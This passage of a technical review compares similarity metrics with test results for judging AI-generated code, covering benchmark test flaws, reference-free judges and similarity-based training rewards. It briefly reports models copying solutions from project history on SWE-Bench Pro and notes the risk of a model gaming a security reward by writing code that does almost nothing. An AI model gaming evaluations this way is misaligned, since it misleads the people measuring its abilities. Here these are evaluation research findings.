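The last column adds up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 30 / (9 × 80) = 0.75. This is a rough estimate because there are only nine models, and the data are compatible with values between about 0.2 and 0.9.

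Most of the agreement comes from the three weakest models, which are at the bottom of both rankings. Among the other six, the rank correlation is only 0.20. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are practically tied on pass@1, yet their average cosines are 0.58 and 0.69. An evaluator with only the cosine would conclude that DeepSeek was clearly better, and would also prefer Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-5.5, although Llama's pass rate is nearly 8 percentage points lower.

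Mistral Medium 3.5 has an average cosine of 0.00 and a pass rate of 0.0% in C#, which is suspicious because its cosine in the other languages is between 0.67 and 0.74. Almost any C# code, right or wrong, would share some tokens with the reference, so the scoring tool probably received no usable completions. But the model apparently did write some, since a language model that rated the completions for relevance and helpfulness gave Mistral's C# code 9.26 out of 10, about the same as its code in other languages. The completions may have been lost or misread before the cosine and pass rate were calculated.

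Leaving out C# for all nine models lowers the overall rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.68, and the correlation among the six best models from 0.20 to −0.03. Without C#, Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest pass rate but the fourth-highest cosine similarity.

Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar but smaller problem in C#, with a cosine of 0.12 and a pass@1 of 9.9%. Kumarappan and colleagues take the agreement as confirmation that the model is weak in C#. However, empty completions would lower both figures, and the model that rated the completions gave Claude's C# similar ratings to its other code. When outputs are missing, cosine and pass@1 can agree even if the cosine provides no information about correctness.

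### Agreement by kind of task

Kumarappan and colleagues also report results for six kinds of task. The next table gives the rank correlation between cosine similarity and pass@1 across the nine models, calculated from those results. It also gives the figures for the two models that tie overall.

| Kind of task | Rank correlation | GPT-5.5: cosine | GPT-5.5: pass@1 | DeepSeek: cosine | DeepSeek: pass@1 |
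|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the purpose of existing code | 0.98 | 0.42 | 37.6% | 0.76 | 55.5% |
| Using a library | 0.90 | 0.67 | 37.5% | 0.67 | 34.5% |
| Continuing a pattern | 0.70 | 0.56 | 48.8% | 0.78 | 60.4% |
| Working from little context | 0.63 | 0.65 | 54.2% | 0.67 | 48.0% |
| Completing complex syntax | 0.55 | 0.67 | 51.4% | 0.71 | 32.4% |
| Translating between code and English | 0.39 | 0.51 | 31.5% | 0.56 | 29.3% |

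DeepSeek's cosine is at least as high as GPT-5.5's in every row, but it passes fewer tasks in four of the six.

The nearly perfect agreement in the first row has two possible explanations. One is that these tasks leave little room for different correct solutions. In one JavaScript example, a subscription class already has a function that checks and records every status change. The model has to add a method that activates a subscription, and the reference does this with two lines that call the existing function and store the time. Most correct answers will look much like the reference, so similarity predicts correctness well.

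The other explanation is missing output. GPT-5.4 Nano's average cosine in this category is only 0.15, lower than expected even from wrong code in the same language. The researchers limited each answer to 800 tokens, and most of the models reason at length before they answer. If the reasoning counts towards the limit, some models may have run out of tokens before writing any code. The cosine would then depend mainly on how often a model finished its answer.

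Cosine similarity and test results disagree most in syntax completion, where DeepSeek has a higher similarity than GPT-5.5 (0.71 against 0.67) but passes 19 percentage points fewer tasks. Kumarappan and colleagues examined DeepSeek's failures by hand and found that its code was often close to the reference but did not work. They conclude that the model relies more on memorised patterns than on understanding.

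Their example suggests a simpler cause. In a C++ task, the model had to finish one function and then define a second, `tuple_sig`, which the code after the gap uses. DeepSeek wrote a correct and compact calculation for the first function but didn't close the function or define `tuple_sig`, so the program failed to compile. The seven other models that failed made the same mistake, and only GPT-5.5 wrote both parts.

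Cosine similarity can easily miss this kind of error, because the score stays high if the missing half of a completion has much the same mix of tokens as the half that is present. One task cannot account for a gap across 300 tasks. The researchers report that stopping early also explains other failures, but this task is their only example, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

### BLEU-type scores on concurrent and translated code

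Two studies from 2026 found similar patterns with BLEU-type scores instead of cosine similarity. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write Java programs for 115 problems that require several threads, parts of a program that run at the same time. Such a program may work or fail depending on the order in which its threads run, so the researchers used a model checker, a tool that systematically works through the possible orders within limits on time and depth. They scored similarity with the parts of CodeBLEU that compare syntax trees and data flow.

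Across the 23 models, the rank correlation between average CodeBLEU and pass@1, again calculated from the published averages, is about 0.64. The same four models rank highest on both measures, but the rankings diverge further down. The small model zephyr:7b averages 0.53 on CodeBLEU but passes only 3.5% of the problems, while wizardcoder:33b averages 0.46 and passes 41.7%. Huang and colleagues also compared individual programs and found that correct ones had a somewhat higher median score than incorrect ones, but the two groups' scores overlapped substantially.

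The pass label is imperfect here because the model checker finds problems such as threads that wait for each other forever, but not wrong results. The researchers inspected 115 of the programs it accepted by hand and found that 106 were correct.

In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) studied decompilation, translating machine code back into a more readable form. They generated 1,024 random C programs that each compute a checksum, a number that depends on the program's intermediate results. They compiled the programs, had a language model from Meta decompile them, and recompiled the output. They counted a translation as correct if the new program produced the same checksum. They then used BLEU and CodeBLEU to compare the original and recompiled machine code.

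For programs compiled without optimisation, the point-biserial correlations were between −0.13 and −0.03, so incorrect translations scored as high as correct ones or slightly higher. With strong optimisation, they ranged from 0.02 for a version of BLEU that counts single tokens to 0.35 for CodeBLEU. Even there, CodeBLEU averaged 0.80 for correct translations and 0.75 for incorrect ones.

These correlations cover only translations that compiled, since the others had no machine code to compare. Leaving out the others could lower a correlation if programs that fail to compile usually look unlike the reference. But such programs can still look similar to it. Nearly all of zephyr's failures in CONCUR were programs that did not compile, and their CodeBLEU scores were among the higher ones in that study.

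## What tests miss and what they wrongly reject

Comparing similarity scores with test results assumes the tests are right. But passing a finite set of tests is only evidence that a program is correct, and a correct program can fail if a test requires something not in the task description. Recent audits of a popular benchmark found many tasks whose tests accept wrong programs and many whose tests reject correct ones.

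### A wrong program that passes

Suppose the task is to decide whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, but years divisible by 100 count only if they are also divisible by 400. This candidate uses only the rule about 4 (`%` gives the remainder of a division):

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

| Test | Correct answer | Candidate's answer |
|---|---|---|
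| `is_leap(2023)` | `False` | `False` |
| `is_leap(2024)` | `True` | `True` |
| `is_leap(2000)` | `True` | `True` |
| `is_leap(1900)` | `False` | `True` |

The candidate passes three tests and fails the fourth. The test for 2000 can't expose the error, even though it seems to check the rule about centuries, because 2000 is a leap year with or without that rule.

A program that is wrong on a share q of the inputs passes n tests with random inputs with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The candidate is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so it has a 98% chance of passing three random tests. It would take 398 random tests to have a 95% chance of exposing the error, but someone who knows the rule can expose it with one.

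### Adding tests to HumanEval

ChatGPT made a similar mistake on a HumanEval task that asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. According to *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, its program converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The program passed the original tests because a set of 2, 3 and 4 happens to come out in order in standard Python, but a set of 1, 6 and 8 comes out as 8, 1, 6.

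The researchers who found this error expanded HumanEval into HumanEval+ in 2023. For each task, ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs, and a program altered them to produce up to 1,000 more. A reference solution supplied the right answers. The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1. (The original figure includes hundreds of random checks in four tasks, so it is higher than Chen and colleagues' 7.7.)

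With one program per task, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% on the new tests, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind, a version of CodeLlama, fell less, from 71.3% to 67.1%, which moved it from slightly behind ChatGPT to ahead of it.

Most of the added tests were unnecessary. A selection of about 16 per task lowered GPT-4's pass rate to 78.0%, almost as much as the full set did. The most useful way to choose them was to keep tests that caught other models' wrong programs.

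The researchers also found errors in 18 of the 164 reference solutions. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects 31 December because it lacks a pair of brackets, and the original tests did not expose this. Such errors also affect similarity scores, since a candidate that copies the faulty solution gets a perfect score.

Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, revised HumanEval again. Their version, HumanEvalNext, has 2,551 test assertions instead of 1,325. They ran ten open models on all three versions:

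| Version | Average tests per task | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 8 | 70.0% |
| HumanEval+ | 764 | 58.7% |
| HumanEvalNext | 16 | 38.8% |

The average score on HumanEvalNext was 31.2 percentage points lower than on HumanEval and 19.9 points lower than on HumanEval+, although HumanEvalNext has far fewer tests than HumanEval+. Stricter tests explain only part of the drop, because Koohestani and colleagues also rewrote the task descriptions, corrected the reference solutions and made some tasks harder. One model, CodeQwen1.5, dropped from 87.2% to 11.0%, which they suggest may be because it had seen the original tasks in training.

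An AI agent also revised the benchmark. The ten models averaged only 21.6% on its version, although two reviewers slightly preferred it to the human-made one. A lower pass rate alone does not show whether the tests catch more wrong programs, the tasks are harder or the tests reject more correct programs.

### Wrong patches that passed SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task gives a model a project's code and a description of a problem, usually a bug report, and the model has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). It does not see the tests, which come from the change that originally fixed the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks in 2024, with three engineers on each task. OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound and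 named the set SWE-bench Verified.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three systems and found that some wrong ones had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the original fix, and these tests succeeded for 29.6% of the patches. Since different behaviour is not always wrong, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% certainly incorrect. They estimate that the three systems' reported success rates were about 6 percentage points too high.

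In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to write extra tests. They found 26 Verified tasks whose tests were too weak. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then to write new tests that rejected them. This strengthened the tests for half of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (20%) from 30 leading systems. The best system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

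One of these tasks involves handing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password `secret`, which is already text, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to text. A test with a number as the password exposes the mistake.

The 20% figure is only as reliable as the new tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, some of the new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues found these tests by inspecting every task, and revised or removed them before the main evaluation. Otherwise, the tests would have rejected some correct patches.

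### Correct patches that failed

The original SWE-bench tests had the same fault. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the description did not mention.

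In one task, a tool that draws diagrams of programs must account for Python's type hints. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that calls the function something else fails before any test runs.

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so about 16% of the whole set would be flawed even if every other task were sound.

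Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 Verified tasks for overly strict tests. Two language models read each task's description and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The study flagged a task only if both models judged its tests too strict. On 206 tasks with known answers, this method flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the Verified tasks, or 23%. The 30 leading systems solved, on average, 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

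This gap could simply mean that the flagged tasks were harder. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the unstated requirements, then reran 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Because loosening any test lets more patches through, they also loosened tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each system would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks. They treat this as an upper limit because some of the patches may still be wrong.

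Weak tests therefore inflate scores, and overly strict tests lower them. The tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered success rates by 14.6 percentage points on average, and the looser tests would raise the typical system's rate by up to 9 points. These errors may partly cancel in a system's overall score, but the result for any misjudged patch is still wrong.

### What became of the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Besides the faulty tests, it found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. A model can therefore pass an unfair test because it has memorized the original fix.

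OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but it withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. Its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, and a review by AI agents with human supervision found 200. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the same tasks for strictness alone, but they couldn't measure false alarms because they had no tasks known to be sound. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) set a minimum standard for test quality and kept 461 of the 731 tasks.

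Researchers still use both benchmarks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a major upgrade to the research group's evaluation set-up in February 2026. However, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the site had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

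### Problems with running the code

A correct program can fail even a good test if something goes wrong when the test runs, such as a missing library or a different version of Python. Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports that it found and fixed several problems in the software that ran its tests.

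The scoring tool can also parse test results incorrectly. SWE-bench's tool extracts test names and results from a text log. If an entry ran over two lines, the tool could record a remark such as "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found such errors in 271 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. After correcting the tool, they found 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

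Evaluators need a time limit because a program may run forever. Koohestani and colleagues allowed 15 seconds per function call. A correct but slow program can exceed such a limit, especially on a busy machine. Three of the 18 faulty HumanEval references gave the right answers but were too slow for inputs of reasonable size.

Nondeterministic programs can behave differently each time they run. Python may list a set of words in a new order each time it starts, so a program that depends on the order may pass once and fail the next time. If a task has 20 tests and each fails by chance 1% of the time, a correct program fails the task 18% of the time. Aggarwal and Hu reran the original tests for this reason and gave no credit to patches whose published failures they could not reproduce.

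A sandbox reduces the risk of running untrusted code, but it must also prevent the model from accessing the answers, as the copied solutions on SWE-Bench Pro show. All this makes testing time-consuming. Yu, Zhu and colleagues needed 300 hours on cloud servers to run their tests, and the first version of HumanEvalNext took more than 100 hours to write.

Some code, such as an unfinished line or commands for an X-ray instrument that isn't connected, cannot run in an ordinary test. A study has to leave this code out or count it as a failure, and either choice can affect the study's correlations.

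### Comparing intermediate values

Most tests check only a program's final output. An evaluator who also compares values during the run can see where a faulty program diverges from the reference. For example, to calculate `total(3)`, the reference loop produces the running totals 0, 1, 3 and 6, while faulty candidate A stops at 3.

Such checks can help with parallel programs, which divide work among many processors and are hard to debug. Bitan, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) translate programs between serial code and two systems for parallel code, OpenMP and CUDA, in *Latent Reasoning Guidance for Parallel Code Translation*. They count a translation as correct if it compiles, finishes in time and behaves like the reference program on the task's checks, which may compare outputs or checksums.

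In training, Bitan and colleagues used a more detailed score. It combined whether the code compiled, ran and passed the checks with a comparison of the programs' variables, the similarity of their embeddings and a language model's assessment. They trained a small model to predict this score and used it to guide a larger one. With the full score, 42.1% of the translations on 76 test tasks were correct, compared with 26.8% when the training score used only the results of compiling and running the code, and 29.4% when it used only the other three signals. They did not test the variable comparison separately, so its contribution is unclear, and they left it out of the final evaluation.

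Comparing intermediate values can make a test too strict. The formula for `total` has no running total, so a test that required one would reject it. A test that requires exact equality can also reject correct parallel programs, because they may add numbers in a different order, which affects rounding. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, but `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6.

### Finding and repairing mistakes

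A weak test set is easy to repair once someone finds an input that exposes the problem. For example, if a candidate's `is_leap(1900)` returns `True`, anyone can check the calendar rule and see that it should return `False`. The evaluator can then add this test, which will catch the same mistake in every later candidate.

A similarity score does not identify an input for which a program gives the wrong answer. If the reference is `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`, the faulty `is_leap` has a single-token cosine of 0.89, while a correct version that calls Python's `calendar.isleap(year)` scores 0.61. A person can see which tokens differ but still has to work out whether the difference matters.

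Overly strict tests are harder to repair than weak ones. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a failing patch doesn't prove a test is too strict, because the patch may be wrong. Someone has to compare the test with the task's plain-language description. The repair can also make the test too loose. One of their loosened tests accepts any full file path that contains the name `pylint`, including `/tmp/pylint`, which the task gives no reason to accept.

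### How faulty labels distort correlations

When tests label a program wrongly, they also change the measured correlation between similarity and correctness. If the mistakes are unrelated to similarity, the correlation becomes weaker. Suppose the tests accept a share α of the wrong programs and reject a share β of the correct ones, whatever their similarity scores. Then

measured r = true r × (1 − α − β) × √[ c(1 − c) / (p(1 − p)) ]

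where c is the share of programs that are really correct and p is the share that pass. For example, if 50 of 100 programs are correct, and the tests accept 10 of the wrong ones and reject 5 of the correct ones, a true correlation of 0.40 appears as 0.28.

Wrong programs that pass the tests probably have too small an effect to explain the weak correlation of 0.162 that Naik found between CodeBERTScore and test results. About 45% of the programs in that study passed. HumanEval+ caught errors in roughly 15% of GPT-4's passing programs. If the same share of passing programs were wrong in Naik's study, the correlation between CodeBERTScore and actual correctness would be about 0.19.

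Test errors that depend on similarity can have the opposite effect. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* warns that a strict test may reward resemblance to the reference. The `get_annotation` test does this directly, because only patches that use the reference's name can pass. Weak tests may also favour similar programs, since a near copy with one subtle error is more likely to pass than a completely wrong program.

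To see how large this effect can be, suppose 50 programs are correct and 50 are wrong. In each group, 25 have a similarity score of 0.9 and 25 have a score of 0.5, so similarity is unrelated to correctness.

| Tests | Passing programs: 0.9 | Passing programs: 0.5 | Failing programs: 0.9 | Failing programs: 0.5 | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.00 |
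| Reject 15 correct programs that score 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 0.31 |
| Accept 15 wrong programs that score 0.9 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 25 | 0.31 |
| Make both mistakes | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.60 |

If the tests accept wrong programs that resemble the reference and reject correct ones that don't, similarity can appear to predict correctness fairly well even when the two are unrelated. If the tests instead accept wrong programs that look unlike the reference, or reject correct ones that resemble it, a real correlation can shrink or disappear.

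Testing more programs would not remove this bias, because the same tests would mislabel them in the same way. An evaluator can look for the bias by checking some labels by hand. The most informative programs to check are those that pass with a high similarity score or fail with a low one, because wrong labels in these two groups make the correlation look stronger than it is.

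## Scoring code when there are no tests

When code has no tests, similarity to a reference is easiest to defend for estimating how useful a suggestion is to a programmer and for checking code that should look like the reference. Researchers have built other methods for judging correctness without tests, and these mostly do better than plain cosine similarity.

### Code that fails its tests can still be useful

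Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, recruited 49 professional programmers and analysed the answers of 46. For each of a series of HumanEval tasks, the programmers saw the tests, the reference solution and a program by one of five older models. They first judged whether the two programs were equivalent, without knowing which one a model had written. Once told, they rated how useful the model's program would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to turn it into a correct solution similar to the reference.

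Of the 290 generated programs, 77 passed the tests and 213 failed. The programmers found 75 of the passing programs and 90 of the failing ones (42%) at least somewhat useful, so more than half of the useful programs had failed the tests. One failing program lacked only a call to the absolute value function, which a programmer can add in seconds.

Test results had a correlation of 0.61 with ratings of usefulness, compared with 0.48 for edit similarity and 0.36 for BLEU. Ratings of usefulness and effort had a correlation of 0.94. Edit similarity also predicted effort less well than the tests did, at about 0.5 against 0.62, even though it counts edits. This is likely because it counts the edits needed to match the reference, while a programmer only has to make the program work, which takes no edits if it is already correct.

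Dibia and colleagues also combined the two measures:

combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

Here "pass" is 1 or 0. A program that passes scores 1 regardless of its similarity to the reference, and one that fails scores its edit similarity. This raised the correlation with usefulness to 0.70. The gain comes from the failing programs. Those unlike the reference were mostly of little use, while those that resembled it received ratings across the whole scale.

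The combined score still needs tests. Without them, an evaluator has only similarity, whose correlation of 0.48 with usefulness accounts for about 23% of the variance. The 42% is not a rate to expect in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose many tasks on which similarity and test results disagreed. Mentioning the reference in the question about effort may also have favoured similarity.

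They recommend tests where possible and consider edit similarity a reasonable alternative where running the code is impractical. They argue that programmers prefer conventional code, so a correct program that looks very different from the reference should be fairly rare. This is plausible for routine code but not for contest problems, where Wagner et al. found that independent solutions seldom look alike. An embedding cosine may work about as well as edit similarity, since Naik found that CodeBERTScore follows it closely.

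### When the code should look like the reference

A company may want every function that reads from its database to follow the same pattern, such as this one, in which the `with` block closes the session automatically:

```python
def load_user(user_id):
    with db.session() as s:
        return s.get(User, user_id)
```

Suppose a candidate opens the connection with `s = db.connect()` instead of the `with` block and never closes it. The candidate returns the same user as the reference, so an ordinary test would accept it. Its single-token cosine with the reference is 0.93, with or without renaming. A function called `load_order`, which follows the approved pattern for a different table, scores 0.98 after renaming. Ranking `load_order` higher would be wrong for correctness, but it is right for checking the house pattern. With the original names, `load_order` scores only 0.86, so the check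 depends on renaming. A rule that looks for the `with` block would be more exact, but someone would have to write one for each pattern.

Short completions are another favourable case. There are fewer ways to finish a line than to write a program, and a wrong token has more effect on the score. If a completion consists of five different tokens, replacing one with a token that does not occur in the reference lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.8, even if the replacement is harmless.

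Similarity is also suited to detecting near-copies, for example in student assignments or in training data that may contain a benchmark's solutions. A copy with an error in it should still score high, because the goal is to find programs with a common origin. Fedorov and colleagues tested this with rewritten Java files.

### MATCH: embeddings trained on working and failing code

The cosine itself can also be part of a better measure if the embeddings come from different training. Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025), in *MATCH*, compare the candidate with the task description, so their tool needs no reference. One neural network embeds the description and another embeds the code. A further layer maps both vectors into a shared space, and the score is the cosine between them. The training data are programs with known test results:

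loss for a working program = 1 − cosine

loss for a failing program = max(0, cosine − m)

The constant m is a margin. If m were 0.3, a failing program with a cosine of 0.7 would add 0.4 to the loss, and one with a cosine of 0.2 would add nothing. Unlike most training for code search, this training includes failed attempts at the same task.

The table gives correlations with test results for programs Codex generated for HumanEval problems. ICE-Score uses a language model, here GPT-4o, to grade the code.

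| Language | CodeBERTScore, τ | ICE-Score, τ | MATCH, τ | CodeBERTScore, r | ICE-Score, r | MATCH, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 0.547 | 0.616 | 0.673 | 0.406 | 0.499 | 0.700 |
| Python | 0.464 | 0.341 | 0.668 | 0.388 | 0.315 | 0.672 |
| JavaScript | 0.331 | 0.540 | 0.439 | 0.327 | 0.435 | 0.626 |
| C++ | 0.331 | 0.509 | 0.494 | 0.379 | 0.486 | 0.674 |

MATCH beats CodeBERTScore throughout. Its lead over ICE-Score is less clear, because its r is higher in every language but its τ is lower in two. CodeBERTScore's τ values are close to those Zhou and colleagues obtained by comparing programs for the same problem, so τ probably measures how well a score ranks answers to one problem, while r covers all problems together. Part of MATCH's high r may then come from predicting which tasks are easy for Codex, which can be done from the description alone. The training and test programs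 came from random splits of the same data. If programs for one problem fell on both sides of a split, the model could have learned that problem's difficulty directly.

On a larger set of Python programs, MATCH scores correlated with the share of tests passed at r = 0.574, against 0.302 for CodeBERTScore. CodeScore, which also learns from test results, reached 0.577 without using reference code. MATCH's advantage over CodeBERTScore was smaller when the scores were compared with developers' grades for short Python snippets. Its r was higher (0.741 against 0.660), but its τ was slightly lower (0.568 against 0.577).

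A high MATCH score does not guarantee that a program works. One failing Python program scored 0.774. It should return the words with a given number of consonants, but it mishandles capital vowels. Ghoummaid and colleagues consider this score appropriate because the bug is small, and they recommend adding tests for unusual inputs. They also say that MATCH's performance on new kinds of tasks is uncertain. Training it requires programs already labelled as working or failing, so someone still needs tests for a set of similar tasks.

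### CODE-DITING: a language model that reasons about the code

A language model can also judge whether code matches a task description. In *CODE-DITING*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to do this. The models take the task description and the candidate code, without a reference or tests, and produce a chain of reasoning and a verdict of correct or incorrect.

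To make the training data, the researchers had other models write programs, then ran tests to label each one correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, judged each program and explained its reasoning. The researchers discarded every judgement that disagreed with the tests, along with reasoning that a second model found illogical. They trained the small models on 17,000 of the remaining examples, half of them correct programs.

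The model judges each program seven times, and the majority verdict is used. If each judgement were right 70% of the time and the seven were independent, the majority would be right 87% of the time. The actual gain is smaller because the judgements are not independent, as the model tends to misjudge the same program repeatedly. On a single graphics card, seven judgements take about one second with the smaller model and two with the larger one.

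The table shows how often each judge agreed with the test-based labels on programs from three benchmarks. BigCodeBench tasks require calls to many libraries.

| Judge | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-DITING, 1.5 billion | 84.2% | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| CODE-DITING, 7 billion | 88.3% | 80.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 80.7% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 82.8% | 74.8% |
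| Same verdict for every program | 75.0% | 65.9% | 59.9% |

The last row, which is not from the study, shows the result of always giving the more common verdict, which is "correct" for the first two benchmarks and "incorrect" for the third. The larger CODE-DITING model does about as well as GPT-4o and clearly better than the fixed verdict, but it still misjudges more than a quarter of the BigCodeBench programs.

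Yang and colleagues, who had earlier built CodeScore-R, also report the correlation between the models' verdicts and test labels, which averages 0.476 for the smaller model and 0.565 for the larger one. Naik reported a correlation of 0.162 for CodeBERTScore, but on different programs, so the results are only roughly comparable. Unlike a cosine score, a model's written reasoning may identify a specific fault that a person can check.

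### Functional Entropy: comparing the answers with each other

If a model repeatedly gives the same answer to a task, that answer is more likely to be right than if every attempt differs. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to predict correctness without reference code or tests. For each task, a model writes one original program and ten more with some randomness. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, then judges which programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs, and the method groups those together.

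One score, the equivalence rate, is the share of the ten extra programs that are equivalent to the original. Another uses the entropy of the groups:

confidence = 1 − [ −Σ p ln p ] / ln 11

where p is the share of the eleven programs in each group. If the groups have eight, two and one programs, the entropy is 0.76 and the confidence is 0.68. If the original belongs to the group of eight, its equivalence rate is 0.7. If it is the program that nothing else matches, its equivalence rate is 0 but the confidence is still 0.68. Entropy therefore measures how consistently the model handles the task, not how good one particular program is.

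The researchers compared these scores with the average cosine between the original's embedding and those of the other ten programs. They used five models and 1,711 problems. The next table gives the AUC, averaged over the five models from the published results:

| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of embeddings | 0.755 | 0.625 | 0.700 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.783 | 0.672 | – |
| Equivalence rate | 0.853 | 0.668 | 0.726 |
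| Entropy-based confidence | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.756 |

Judging equivalence improved on the cosine most clearly in Python, where it did better for all five models. In Java, it did no better on average than CodeBLEU. The cosine beat the equivalence rate in three cases, one in Java and two in SQL.

Even the cosine similarity between a model's own programs predicts correctness fairly well, with an AUC of 0.755 in Python. Similarity to a reference gives poor results, but this comparison measures something different. When a model's programs resemble each other, the task is probably easy for that model. The AUC compares answers to different tasks, so a measure can score well just by recognising the easy ones.

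The scores can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all eleven programs stop one number too early, like candidate A, every score will indicate full confidence. When the judge ruled two programs equivalent, running them confirmed 93 to 97% of its verdicts. The judge missed equivalences more often, affecting 10 to 18% of the Python programs and possibly as many as 45% of the SQL queries. Bouchard and colleagues prefer running the code when good tests and a reliable environment are available.

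### Similarity as a training reward

Similarity can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a task, a reward function scores each answer, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A reward based on tests is often zero for every answer to a hard task, so the model learns nothing from that task. Similarity gives a graded reward without running the code.

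The best-known example, *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), uses text matching instead of cosine similarity. It trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to fix reported bugs in public software projects. A patch in the wrong format received −1. Any other patch received a score between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the patch the project had accepted, computed with *difflib*, a Python module that finds matching stretches of text. Unlike cosine similarity between count vectors, this measure takes order into account, so it gives `a - b` and `b - a` a score of 0.6 instead of 1.

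The table compares single patches on SWE-bench Verified, when the model already knew which files to change:

| Model | Correct format | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Trained to imitate example solutions | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original model comes from learning the format. The model trained with the similarity reward scores about 5 percentage points higher than the one trained on example solutions, which is the fairer comparison. Running code also contributed to the paper's headline result of 41.0%, which used generated tests to choose among 500 patches per task.

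Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the accepted patch and 0 for anything else. This worked less well because the model almost never produced an exact copy, so the average reward stayed near zero. They acknowledge that rewarding similarity may discourage a model from exploring different solutions that work equally well.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) suggests that text similarity is least reliable when a patch looks unlike the reference. The paper compares text similarity with a language model's judgement of whether two patches mean the same thing, using each as the reward for bug fixing. The language model's judgement gave better results. It remained useful even for patches whose text differed greatly, whereas text similarity was unreliable below about 0.5.

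### A syntax-tree reward for secure code

Similarity can instead keep a model close to its earlier behaviour while training changes something else. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code with fewer security flaws. A model can easily appear to achieve this by writing code that does almost nothing, so they compared each new program with the one the same model wrote before the security training. The earlier program serves as the reference, although nobody has confirmed that it is correct.

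The tree similarity is the number of matching subtrees divided by the number of subtrees in the earlier program, after removing the leaves, which hold the names. The full reward is

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + tree similarity)

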